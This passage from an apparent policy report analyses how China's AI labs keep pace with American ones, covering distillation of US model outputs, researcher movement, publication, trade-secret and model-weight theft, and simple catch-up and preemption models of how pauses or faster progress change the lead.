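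Interconnects estimated that the February exchanges came to between 150 and 400 billion tokens, at 10,000 to 25,000 tokens each. CNAS argues that even divided among the three companies, this is orders of magnitude more than the 6.4 billion tokens of worked examples that Epoch AI estimates DeepSeek used for R1. But the shares were unequal, and DeepSeek accounted for less than 1 per cent of the exchanges. At the same rate, that makes 1.5 to 3.8 billion tokens, fewer than in the R1 examples. Interconnects expected this to have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model. That expectation may be out of date, because DeepSeek's count for two weeks in July was about 80 times its February count. MiniMax's share, at 130 billion tokens or more, could have improved a model's later training a good deal.

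Chinese critics accuse the United States of using the issue to hold China back. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai described the Kratsios memo as part of a new round of technology controls and attributed the controls to American unease about China's progress, particularly its open models. But CNAS quotes Wang Xiang, a researcher at the same university, as saying that Chinese AI companies "must break free from their reliance on shortcuts".

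American labs learn from Chinese models too. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* reports that Thinking Machines used data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to start fine-tuning its model Inkling. This was legal because K2.5 is open, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit using their models this way.

The American accusers have a lot to gain. Cheaper Chinese models compete with their products, and Anthropic has consistently supported export controls on advanced chips. In its February post, Anthropic argued that Chinese progress depends "in significant part" on American models, so people are wrong to take it as evidence that the controls have failed. OpenAI and Anthropic also championed the investigation that led to the September advisory, according to Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026). These interests give more reason to be wary of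 claims about how much the copying matters than of the claim that it happened. The sceptics have interests too. Lambert builds open models with synthetic data, and Beren writes that his own company, Zyphra, also prefers distilling from models to paying human experts.

### How much of the followers' progress it explains

Nobody has a good measurement of how much distillation contributes to a company's progress. According to CNAS, researchers could get one by training the same Chinese model twice under identical conditions, once with the distilled data and once without. Outside analysts have neither the model nor the data, and the training would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Epoch AI has tested some publicly available distilled models and found meaningful gains on specific benchmarks, but those gains can't be used to estimate the effect on a whole company's progress.

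Benchmark scores don't settle the matter either. Chinese models come closer to American ones on coding and science than on abstract puzzles. CNAS acknowledges that this could be because coding and science are easier to distil, or because Chinese companies spend their limited resources on skills customers will pay for.

CNAS therefore relies partly on the companies' behaviour as evidence. It argues that capable companies in a fiercely competitive market would be making a remarkable mistake if distillation were not helping them. But distillation costs little compared with most ways of improving a model, so it can be worth doing even if it contributes only a small part of the result. thezvi notes that Moonshot would do it even if it helped only a little.

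For K3, there is at least a rough estimate, by the independent AI researcher Gavin Leech, of what contributed to the model's capabilities. mtslive, who cites it in *America First*, did not know how confident Leech was in it and called the whole discussion speculation. thezvi thinks distillation is clearly part of K3's story but "nothing close to the whole story". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser now at OpenAI, did not think it could explain away K3's performance, even though his employer is one of the accusers. K3's preliminary score on the Epoch index also falls exactly on the existing Chinese trend, so there is no sudden jump to explain, though earlier copying may have contributed to the trend itself.

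K3 also contains work that Moonshot could not have taken from another model's answers, because those answers don't show how the model is built. One example is Kimi Delta Attention, which lets a model connect distant parts of a long text with less computation. SemiAnalysis traces it through a series of earlier designs. Moonshot claims that this and other changes made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as K2 at turning computing power into capability.

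The leaders have a better record of finding the next big method than of inventing more efficient designs. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* points out that modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from OpenAI and Google, which have far more computing power than most of their competitors. Followers later reproduced these methods. They can do that without distillation, so a follower may depend heavily on the leader's ideas but only slightly on its models' outputs.

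The timing of China's progress also fits poorly with the agencies' claim that distillation is at the core of that progress. SCSP's chart of the Epoch index shows the American lead shrinking from about 26 points in September 2023 to about three in January 2025. The agencies date the distillation campaigns to late 2024 or earlier, so much of China's progress may have come before them. The lead then grew to about nine points by November 2025, while the alleged copying continued. This evidence is weak, because earlier copying may have gone unnoticed and the lead might have grown faster without the copying. SCSP warns that the scores don't show how much of the progress came from Chinese engineering and how much from distillation.

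Distillation's share of a follower's progress may not be well defined. If a teacher model's examples give a student its first successes and reinforcement learning then builds on them, neither would have achieved as much alone, and there is no single correct way to divide the credit. The relevant measure for the time lead is how many months a follower would lose if it could no longer copy the leader.

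Beren does not think Chinese companies would lose much without distillation. They could pay Chinese experts to write examples, as American companies already do with their own experts, or have a model answer each question many times and train it on the best answers. Both take more money or computing power than distillation. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts a temporary setback, worst for independent laboratories such as Moonshot and milder for big technology companies with their own data. CNAS is less sure that distilled data would be easy to replace, because China's industry for expert-written training data is underdeveloped. Lambert thinks distillation matters less as reinforcement learning makes up more of training. None of them estimates the loss in months, so these sources don't establish how much a slower American frontier would slow China down.

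If the copying stopped now, followers would also keep what they have already learned. CNAS notes that once one Chinese company has trained a capability into an open-weight model, other Chinese developers can freely distil it from that model. A cut-off would mainly delay followers in gaining capabilities that no open model has yet.

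## Staff movement, publication and theft

A follower can also hire the leader's researchers, read their papers, find the same methods independently or steal files. RAND, an American research organisation, explains in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that someone with stolen weights can use the model almost at once. Ideas take longer to put to use. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that a stolen training method is valuable only to a developer with enough computing power, data and engineers to use it.

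They also give a sense of what good methods are worth. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. If that pace held, a developer whose methods were m months out of date would need

2^(m/8)

times as much computing power as the leader for the same result. That is about 1.7 times at six months and 2.8 times at a year, so a follower can make up for old methods with more chips if it has them.

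### Staff

Researchers who change employers know from their first day which methods worked and which expensive experiments failed, so the new employer can skip the failures. They can't legally bring code or data, and they leave behind the colleagues and computing clusters they worked with.

In June 2025 Meta agreed to pay about $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of the data company Scale AI, and put Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, in charge of Meta's AI work. Sam Altman said that Meta was offering OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million, which Meta's chief technology officer disputed. By late July Shengjia Zhao, a co-creator of ChatGPT, was chief scientist of Meta's new laboratory. In January 2026 OpenAI rehired Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, who had left to help found Thinking Machines.

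These moves took know-how from one American company to another, which need not affect the American lead over China. Some researchers have gone to Chinese companies. Wu Yonghui left Google for ByteDance in 2025, and Tencent made Yao Shunyu, formerly of OpenAI, its chief AI scientist that December. But when Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution traced the careers of DeepSeek's researchers in 2025, they found that more than half had never studied or worked outside China. DeepSeek therefore can't have got most of its expertise by hiring from American laboratories.

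California makes it unusually easy to change jobs. Under a rule from 1872, its courts refuse to enforce non-compete clauses, which bar employees from joining a competitor for some time after they leave. The legal scholar Ronald Gilson argued in 1999 that this rule helped Silicon Valley overtake the technology companies around Boston by letting knowledge spread faster between firms. Britain allows reasonable non-competes, and Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind was using them to stop some of its British staff from joining competitors for up to a year. With competitors only months behind, much of what a researcher knows about current methods would be out of date by the end of that year.

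An American company can still sue over trade secrets, but trade secret law protects specific confidential information, not a person's general skill. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, accused a former engineer, Xuechen Li, of copying confidential files before taking a job at OpenAI. It sued OpenAI a month later. In February 2026 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the complaint against OpenAI but allowed xAI to amend it. She found that xAI had alleged misconduct by departing employees but not enough by OpenAI itself. Lawsuits like these may deter people from taking files, but they do much less to stop people from using what they remember.

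### Publication and independent discovery

Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind most current language models, in 2017. Arbel and Tokson (2026) recall in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that OpenAI, then a small laboratory, used it to overtake Google. The leading companies have since become more secretive. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's design and training method. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun delaying strategically important papers by six months, which is about as long as many of the measured lags between leaders and followers.

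A new product shows competitors that a method works, even if the company doesn't publish the method. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, it said that it had used reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason step by step, and that results improved with more training and more thinking time. It didn't publish the details of its method, and it hid most of the model's reasoning. Arbel and Tokson argue that seeing the approach succeed was enough for competitors to redirect their efforts towards it.

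| Developer | Early reasoning model | Release | Time after o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | – |
| DeepSeek | R1-Lite-Preview | 20 November 2024 | 10 weeks |
| Alibaba | QwQ-32B-Preview | 28 November 2024 | 11 weeks |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 19 December 2024 | 14 weeks |
| DeepSeek | R1 | 20 January 2025 | 19 weeks |
| Moonshot | Kimi k1.5 | 20 January 2025 | 19 weeks |
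| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 24 weeks |

DeepSeek probably could not have started from nothing in ten weeks. The rule it used to score R1's attempts at each question came from a paper it had published in February 2024, seven months before o1-preview. Google and Anthropic had far more computing power than DeepSeek and still took longer to release a reasoning model, so the order of release is weak evidence of who relied most on OpenAI. DeepSeek may have found part of the method independently, learned from o1 that it was worth pursuing and, if OpenAI's accusation is right, copied some of o1's reasoning.

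These lags, like others between release dates, make the followers look slightly faster than they were. Several of their models were weaker than o1, and the press had reported on an OpenAI reasoning project called Strawberry in July 2024.

DeepSeek's detailed published account of R1 spread much faster. Within days, researchers at Berkeley used a similar method to teach a small model a number game for about $30. They reproduced the basic effect, but their model was far less capable than R1. Leaders also learn from followers. According to Arbel and Tokson, Meta reportedly set up engineering "war rooms" to work out DeepSeek's techniques.

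The idea behind reasoning models may have spread unusually fast. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite it as one that outsiders can easily notice and reverse-engineer, whereas a subtle training trick may leave no visible sign. They estimate that a new method can stay valuable for weeks to years, depending partly on how soon someone else discovers it.

### The theft of Google's files

The best-documented theft from a leading AI company involved technical files but no model weights. Linwei Ding, a software engineer, joined Google in 2019. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, he uploaded confidential files to his personal Google Cloud account between May 2022 and May 2023. They covered Google's own AI chips, its systems based on graphics chips, a networking component and the software that coordinates thousands of chips to train large models.

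While still at Google, Ding founded Zhisuan, a company in China. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a Zhisuan document that mentioned experience with Google's computing platform and added, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Ding resigned in December 2023, less than two weeks after downloading the files to his own computer.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* said he had stolen the material for China's benefit. But on 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions because he found insufficient evidence that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. Chhabria upheld the trade-secret convictions, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing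 AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported. On 1 September he sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison.

Chhabria's descriptions of the theft are hard to reconcile. In August he called it "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. At the sentencing he called it a "systematic, brazen effort".

Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage charges. On 19 October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, the investment firm MiraclePlus and three linked entities. It said MiraclePlus had given Zhisuan early funding, which MiraclePlus denies in The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. Associated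 Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry said the country's AI achievements had nothing to do with stolen trade secrets.

The court had to decide whether Ding stole trade secrets, but not how many months they would have saved a Chinese developer, so the case provides almost no evidence about the size of the American lead. Zhisuan developed a software platform for training models, but plans for systems built around Google's own chips are of limited use to a start-up without those chips, unless it can pass the plans on to a company with more resources.

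### Stolen weights

A thief who takes the weights of a finished model needs much less. According to RAND, the thief needs enough computing power to run the model and its architecture, the structure the weights fit into. The thief may be able to infer the architecture from the weights. RAND put the cost of running such a model in 2024 at under half a cent per thousand tokens, while GPT-4's training reportedly cost $78 million.

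The main difficulty in stealing a frontier model is getting the file out. The model takes up terabytes, and one terabyte takes about 22 hours to send at 100 megabits per second. But an important research idea may be short enough to leak in a conversation at a party, as participants in a workshop held by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues said.

RAND interviewed 32 experts and identified 38 ways to steal model weights, including software flaws, bribery and armed break-ins. It defined five levels of security, from level 1, which protects against amateurs, to level 5, which protects against the most capable states' top-priority operations. In 2023 Dario Amodei had already said that a state that made stealing Anthropic's weights a top priority "would succeed," as quoted by Schneider and Mittelsteadt in *The Key To Winning The Global AI Race*.

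Since 2024, progress in describing good security has been clearer than companies' progress in achieving it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended RAND's five security levels to research ideas and found 44 ways those ideas could leak. In May 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published the first version of a standard for level 5, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. The Institute for Security and Technology says in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that current best practice at frontier companies falls short of that level. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, a specialist guessed that most of these companies were between levels 2 and 3, with a few perhaps starting on level 4. Outsiders can't check because companies don't publish their levels.

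Neither of the two model-weight leaks that RAND cites required a break-in. Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers in early 2023, and someone soon posted them online. In January 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had leaked an older model.

The clearest confirmed leak of 2026 was also an accident. On 31 March Anthropic mistakenly published the source code of its programming assistant, Claude Code, in a public software package. Competitors could see how Anthropic had built the tools around its model, but the leak didn't include the model's weights, so they still had to supply a model of their own.

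No theft of model weights from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google has become public. This is only weak evidence that none has happened, because national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of sophisticated state attacks they knew of had never become public.

If a follower stole the leader's best model, the time lead would drop to zero that day. It would start to grow again once the leader had a better model, unless the thief could use the stolen one to speed up its own research. A model's weights reveal some of the methods behind it but not how to build the next one. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore think certain ideas are in some ways worth more than any single model, since a developer can apply them to successive generations of models.

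### How other technologies spread

In *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985), the economist Edwin Mansfield asked 100 American firms how soon competitors found out about their work. Competitors generally knew of a decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months, and knew in detail how it worked within about a year of its development. They learned from departing employees, suppliers, customers and informal contact between engineers, much as AI companies do now.

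Finding out how something works is only part of imitating it. In *Imitation Costs and Patents* (1981), Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner studied 48 new products from the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. On average, imitators spent about 65 per cent as much money as the innovator and took about 70 per cent as long. The figures varied a lot between products, and in about one case in seven, imitation cost at least as much as the original innovation.

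The 70 per cent figure doesn't measure the lag directly, because the lag also depends on when the imitator starts. If the leader needs T months and the follower starts s months after the leader, the follower finishes

s + 0.7T − T = s − 0.3T

months later. For a project of 12 months, a follower who waits for the finished product is 8.4 months behind, while one who hears about the project halfway through is only 2.4 months behind. Rumours about a competitor's research can therefore matter as much as the research papers.

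*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), a study of states and weapons by Andrea and Mauro Gilli, is much less encouraging for imitators. They argue that modern weapons have so many interacting parts that small errors can ruin the whole weapon, and that much of the knowledge needed to avoid those errors exists only in experienced organisations. Imperial Germany soon built battleships like Britain's *Dreadnought* of 1906, but China had far more trouble imitating the American F-22 fighter, despite extensive espionage. China's J-20 entered service more than a decade after the F-22, and its engines remained a particular weakness.

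The measured AI lags of roughly four to eight months are much closer to Mansfield's results than to the decade-long lag for the fighter. Arbel and Tokson's explanation is that leads in stealth aircraft and advanced chipmaking depend on factories, huge investments and unwritten manufacturing knowledge, whereas AI methods spread through papers, staff and access to models. Schneider and Mittelsteadt made the same distinction in 2023, when they predicted that any lead in AI methods would be "fleeting at best".

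The Gillis' argument can still explain who is able to follow quickly. DeepSeek and Moonshot already have large teams that have trained several generations of models, so they can use a new idea soon after they hear of it. A country without such a team might need years, even if it had every relevant paper. Mansfield's averages come from established firms in ordinary industries, so they are more useful for estimating how fast DeepSeek or Moonshot could follow than how fast such a country could.

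### What does not leak

Chips are the scarcest input for Chinese developers. In July 2026 Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss just made the case for export controls* reported leaked remarks that DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, made to investors. Liang said he needed 200,000 Huawei 950 chips to train a frontier model and that Huawei could supply only 16,000. He expected the shortage to last at least three years. In 2023 Schneider and Mittelsteadt thought that China might be a year or two from making chips roughly competitive with Nvidia's unless the United States tightened its export controls. The United States tightened them that October.

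A follower can obtain chips by smuggling them or renting them abroad. Kratsios, of the White House, said that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on advanced Nvidia chips that were either smuggled into China or accessed remotely in Thailand. Both methods are harder to hide when more chips are involved.

A follower can't get electricity through staff movement, publication or theft, but it may be ahead of the leader in electricity supply. Arbel and Tokson suggest that power and industrial capacity will eventually limit AI development, and that competitors may have an advantage over American companies in both.

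AI developers still need money even when the ideas are free. DeepSeek became famous for spending only $5.6 million on computing power for V3's final training run, but that figure left out its earlier research and experiments. Analysts cited by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put its total spending on servers at around $1.6 billion.

Someone who moves to a competitor takes only their own share of the team's unwritten know-how, and some methods also depend on tens of thousands of lines of code that nobody could memorize. Followers mostly have to build this know-how by training models themselves. DeepSeek and Moonshot have been doing that since 2023, but a new company with only Ding's files would have to start from the beginning.

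## What a leader gains by moving faster

The keep-moving claim rests on the assumption that a faster leader stays further ahead. But a faster leader also gives its followers more to copy, so its gain depends on how much of their progress comes from copying rather than from their own research. Economists have a simple model of this kind of catching up. It is only an illustration when applied to AI, but it helps to show which facts the claim depends on.

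### A model of catching up

Nelson and Phelps (1966), in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, wanted to explain how education helps new technology spread. They noted that better-educated American farmers adopted new methods early, while less educated farmers prudently waited until the methods had worked for their friends. Nelson and Phelps first assumed that everyday practice trails the best available technology by a fixed number of years, however fast that technology advances. They found this unsatisfactory because people with more to gain from new techniques should adopt them sooner, so they instead assumed that users close a constant share of the remaining gap in each period. Under this assumption, users catch up faster the further behind they are.

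Those users only adopt what others have discovered. In *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion*, Benhabib and Spiegel (2002) compared the productivity of countries and assumed that followers also make some progress of their own.

For AI, suppose the leader advances by s points a month on some index of capability. The follower adds f points a month from its own research and also closes a share k of the capability gap, G. The gap then changes at the rate

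dG/dt = s − f − kG.

It stops changing when the right-hand side is zero, which happens at

G = (s − f) / k.

From then on both sides advance by s points a month, so the follower needs G/s months to reach the leader's present level. The time lead is therefore

T = (1/k)(1 − f/s).

With s = 1.25, the leader gains 15 points a year, close to the recent pace of the frontier on Epoch AI's index. The value k = 0.25 is a convenient choice that gives realistic lags. The table compares a pure copier, which makes no progress of its own (f = 0), with a mixed follower, which copies and also adds half a point a month from its own research (f = 0.5).

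| Leader's speed | Gap to pure copier | Time lead over pure copier | Gap to mixed follower | Time lead over mixed follower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half (0.625 points a month) | 2.5 points | 4 months | 0.5 points | 0.8 months |
| Normal (1.25) | 5 points | 4 months | 3 points | 2.4 months |
| Double (2.5) | 10 points | 4 months | 8 points | 3.2 months |

If the leader doubles its speed, its gap over the pure copier doubles, but its time lead stays at four months. Its time lead over the mixed follower grows, because the follower's own progress of half a point a month is now a smaller fraction of the leader's pace. The first doubling adds 0.8 months to that lead, the next would add 0.4 and the one after that 0.2. Moving faster lengthens the time lead only against followers that make progress of their own, and the time lead can never exceed 1/k, which is four months here.

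These values apply once the gap has settled. In the first few months after the leader doubles its speed, its time lead over the pure copier falls to about 3.1 months, because the copier has more to learn from. In Nelson and Phelps' own equations, technology grows by a percentage instead of a fixed number of points, and a faster frontier shortens the lag permanently. With the same k, raising growth from 5 to 10 per cent a month would cut the lag from about 3.6 months to 3.4.

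A supporter of the keep-moving claim could answer that the capability gap is what counts. A customer choosing between two models today doesn't care how soon the worse one will improve, and a 10-point lead is worth more to a seller than a 5-point lead. That's a reasonable defence of speed for a company with something to sell, but a poor defence of David Sacks's remark that "every month counts", because moving faster doesn't put the leader more months ahead of a rival that copies it.

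Moving faster helps a leader most when its competitor hardly relies on copying, as is roughly the case between two top American companies. If the competitor adds a full point a month by itself, the leader is 0.8 months ahead at normal speed. Doubling its pace triples that lead to 2.4 months, assuming the competitor doesn't respond. If the competitor doubles its own research too, the lead returns to 0.8 months, and both companies have paid for the extra research. Under the same equation, speeding up can therefore look sensible for a company but nearly useless for a country whose followers mostly copy.

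The frontier has moved faster since reasoning models arrived, yet the American time lead over China has stayed within its earlier range. That would happen if China were mostly copying, but also if its own research had sped up as much as America's, because T depends on the ratio of f to s. The steady lag doesn't show which explanation is right, and they have very different implications for what would happen if the leader slowed down.

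### When the leader stops

Suppose the leader pauses altogether, so s = 0. If the gap at that moment is G₀, then after t months it is

G(t) = (G₀ + f/k) e^(−kt) − f/k.

The pure copier starts 5 points behind. After three months of the pause it is 2.4 points behind, and after six months it is 1.1 points behind. It keeps narrowing the gap but never passes the leader, because it can learn only from the leader. The mixed follower starts 3 points behind and catches up after about 3.7 months. It then has nothing left to copy and continues at its own rate of half a point a month, so it would end a year-long pause about 4 points ahead.

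Qian quotes Dario Amodei's rule that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead. In this model, the rule is somewhat too strict for a full pause. The leader was 2.4 months ahead of the mixed follower, but the follower takes more than 1.5 times that long to overtake, because it has less to copy as the gap closes. The rule doesn't apply against the pure copier.

A slowdown is less risky than a pause. At half speed, the leader keeps its full four-month lead over the pure copier, but its lead over the mixed follower shrinks to 0.8 months. In general, the leader stays ahead as long as s is larger than f. A government considering a slowdown therefore needs to know how fast its followers would advance with nobody in front of them.

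### The dependence argument

In the summer of 2026, supporters of slower AI development circulated an open letter called Pacing the Frontier. The familiar objection was that China would overtake the United States. mtslive noticed that some people who made it also said Chinese companies progress by copying American models. If they are right about the copying, slowing American models might slow Chinese ones too, without a treaty. mtslive admitted that the evidence was mostly "a few interesting tweets".

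Some of the premises come from the leading companies. Anthropic wrote that Chinese laboratories have built models close to America's only because of their talent, their skill in exploiting loopholes in export controls and their distillation of American models. Of these, only distillation would stop producing gains if American models stopped improving. The talent and the chips would remain. Anthropic's list is therefore consistent with Amodei's fear of being overtaken, but it doesn't support the idea that Chinese laboratories only copy.

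*If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, makes the fullest version of the argument. It uses the term "drafting", from cycling, where riders save energy by staying close behind the leader. Distillation is one way of drafting. Followers can also use efficiency gains that American companies have already proven, and can buy training data and practice environments much more cheaply some months after the leading companies paid full price for them. The article estimates that China is six to seven months behind with drafting and would be 13 to 14 months behind without it.

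Those figures build on work by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. It estimated that America's roughly 16-fold advantage in computing power should give it a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation lets Chinese companies recover about half of that. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* compares the effect of distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

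If 16 times as much computing power is worth 13 months, each doubling is worth a little over three. American companies that gave up half their computing power would lose about three months of their lead and keep about half of it. This is why ChinaTalk thinks that limits on computing power would shrink the US lead substantially but probably not eliminate it. By the same estimate, adding chips is a hard way to extend the lead, since three extra months would take twice as many and followers would copy part of the result.

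The 13-month estimate supports slowing down, or stopping for some months, but not an open-ended pause until the safety problems are solved. It assumes that China could keep advancing at the American pace, though from behind, without any help, because its own computing power is growing too. If American progress stopped, China would therefore catch up in about 13 months by its own efforts, or sooner if it kept copying, and would then continue to advance.

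Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* gives an earlier version with much larger numbers. It describes a Chinese "fast follow" strategy, in which smuggled chips and stolen advances keep the gap to one or two years instead of four or five. Measured lags have been well below either figure, so estimates of how far behind China would be without American technology should have wide error bars.

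### Holding models back

The leader can also slow its releases without slowing its research. mtslive raises this possibility, and ChinaTalk gives an example in which learning from released American models saves Chinese developers six months, and American companies hold each new model for an extra six months. Chinese developers then lose about six months of new models to learn from, and the two countries' relative position may hardly change.

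The catch-up model gives an even more favourable result for the leader. If followers can copy only what is public, and the leader holds every model for d months, its lead in public models settles where it was before, while its private lead grows to

T + d.

A three-month delay would raise the private lead over the pure copier from four months to seven, and over the mixed follower from 2.4 months to 5.4. No increase in speed could raise either lead that much. The actual gain would be smaller, because staff still change jobs and ideas still leak while a model is waiting for release. The delay would also cost sales, and an American company that waits alone may lose them to an American competitor that doesn't. A release delay gives safety researchers more time to test each model, but it doesn't slow the growth of capabilities, because research continues at full speed.

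### Replies to the dependence argument

Critics of the dependence argument reply, first, that followers do a lot of research themselves. Beren says the difficult parts of reinforcement learning are building varied practice tasks that a model can't cheat on, checking its answers reliably and keeping a large training system stable. A company has to learn to do these things itself, whatever data it copies. Moonshot denies that Kimi K3's gains came from distillation and credits changes to the model's design, though it has an obvious interest in saying so. Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the model-ranking company Arena, told The Information that K3 challenged the perception that Chinese open models advance simply by learning from American ones, but a high ranking can't show where a model's abilities came from. Still, the case against f = 0 is strong, although nobody has a good estimate of f.

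A harder objection to the dependence argument is that followers could stop copying. A company copies because it is easier than original research, but when little is left to copy, it can move the same people to original research. Benhabib and Spiegel describe a follower that divides its skilled people between imitation and innovation. The return to imitation shrinks with the gap, so below some threshold the follower does better to move everyone to innovation.

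Suppose the pure copier could make half a point of original progress a month if it gave up copying. With k = 0.25, copying brings in less than that once the gap is under 2 points. If the leader pauses, the gap falls from 5 points to 2 in about 3.7 months. The copier then switches to its own research and draws level four months later. It overtakes the leader after about 7.7 months, whereas it never would if it only copied. A leader that assumes copiers will keep copying may therefore overestimate how long it can safely pause.

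How quickly real companies could make that switch is a matter of judgement. thezvi thinks China is deliberately following, and that moving into the lead would be a "huge, difficult and expensive transition" that would take a while even if America paused. The example's half a point a month may therefore be too generous at first. But a long enough pause would still give China time to complete the transition.

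Interconnected once suggested that tolerating some distillation might help keep a competitor behind, because a model trained on another model's answers can't surpass it. In this report's terms, easy copying may discourage a follower from raising f. Interconnected also questioned this, because the people training the competitor's models are capable and may overtake the leader whether or not distillation continues.

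Followers also keep the outputs they have already collected, and Beren says that reasoning examples from existing models are now all over the internet. These outputs can't contain abilities that the American models lacked when they produced them, so they would delay a slowdown in China but not prevent one. But if a Chinese company has six months of useful training material left, a three-month American pause may hardly slow it down.

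The closest thing to a test came in November 2026, when The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reported that Z.ai had missed the planned release date for its next flagship model, GLM-5.5. One unnamed source blamed this partly on American companies' increasingly effective safeguards against distillation, which supports the view that copying matters to Z.ai's progress. However, Z.ai had just released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model, so losing some access to American outputs had not stopped it from releasing models.

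New limits on computing power make the episode harder to interpret. A rule restricting Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in foreign data centres took effect on 19 November, and the same source thought it could delay GLM-5.5 into 2027. Another source said Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all foreign computing power. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says that blocking distillation hurts sooner, by slowing the later training behind intermediate releases, while limits on computing power hurt the huge initial training runs that flagship models need.

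If Chan is right, much of China's dependence is on American chips rather than American models. 80,000 Hours expects American chips to provide about two-thirds of Chinese AI computing power by the end of 2027. Slower progress at the American frontier would not reduce that supply, and could even increase it if American companies trained less and bought fewer chips, leaving more for others to rent.

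### What the catch-up model leaves out

The value of k is fixed in the equations, but it may rise with each release. A new American model gives followers better answers to train on and a better assistant for their programmers. Once one follower publishes the weights of a model trained on those answers, the others can copy that model too. If doubling the leader's speed raised k from a quarter to a third, the time lead over the mixed follower would stay at 2.4 months, and the lead over the pure copier would fall from four months to three.

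There is some reason to suspect this is happening. UK AISI's estimates of open models' lag in hacking ability fell between 2025 and mid-2026, while American models were improving quickly. But followers' own research may also have improved over that period, which would look the same as a higher k in the equation for T.

k may also fall when the gap is large, and this gives the keep-moving claim its best chance. Benhabib and Spiegel tested a version in which distance makes technology harder to adopt, so copying can add only so much however far behind the follower is. The ceiling of 1/k then disappears. A leader that advances faster than the follower's own research and its fastest possible copying combined will pull away for good. This version fitted their data on 84 countries from 1960 to 1995 better than the one with a constant share. It implied that 27 of the countries had too little education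 in 1960 to keep up with American productivity growth, and 22 of those did fall further behind.

DeepSeek and Moonshot don't look much like those 22 countries. They have skilled teams, and faster American progress in recent years has not left them behind. A shortage of chips could put them in a similar position, though, if the next American models are too large for them to imitate however much they spend. In that case extra American speed might produce a lasting lead, but much of that lead would be due to whatever kept the chips scarce.

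Finally, the leader chooses s in the equations, but s may also depend on the leader's capability. If better models speed up the research that produces their successors, s rises as the leader's capability does, and a three-month pause sets the leader back by more than three months' worth of points. The followers' f would also rise as they got similar tools. The delay would be short for tools sold publicly and possibly much longer for tools the leader keeps to itself.

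## Preemption games: how fear of being beaten brings adoption forward

The catch-up model takes each side's speed as given, but real developers choose when to move based on what they expect their rivals to do. A company with a new AI model can release it now, or spend two more months testing it and making it cheaper to run. Even if it would prefer to wait, it may release now because it thinks a competitor is about to launch something similar. Economists call this a preemption game, in which each player would gain by waiting but fears that the other will move first.

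The theory grew out of questions about firms that adopt new machinery, enter markets or file patents. It applies fairly well to an AI company deciding when to launch a product, but less well to governments, whose gains from being first are much harder to quantify.

### The race to adopt first

Fudenberg and Tirole developed the standard model in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (1985). Two identical firms can each adopt a new technology at any date. Neither can undo its decision, and each sees immediately when the other has adopted. The cost of adopting falls over time, which is the reason to wait.

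A firm has reason to hurry because an early adopter takes business from its rival. Hendricks (1992), in *Reputations in the adoption of a new technology*, ranks a firm's profits in the four possible situations. Profits are lowest when only the rival has adopted, higher when neither firm has, higher still when both have, and highest when only the firm itself has.

The way to solve the game is to start at the end. Once one firm has adopted, the other has nobody left to beat. It waits until the saving from further delay no longer makes up for the profit it is missing. If adopting second raises its profit by Δ per period, the cost starts at C and falls at rate a, and the interest rate is r, it adopts at the date T that satisfies

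Δ = (a + r) C e^(−aT).

Steg (2015) plots the model with specific numbers in *Preemptive Investment under Uncertainty*, scaled up here for convenience. The technology costs 100 at the start, the cost falls by 8 per cent a period and the interest rate is 2 per cent. A firm earns nothing until it adopts, then 3 a period while it is the only adopter and 1.2 a period once both have adopted. With these numbers, the second firm adopts in period 26.5.

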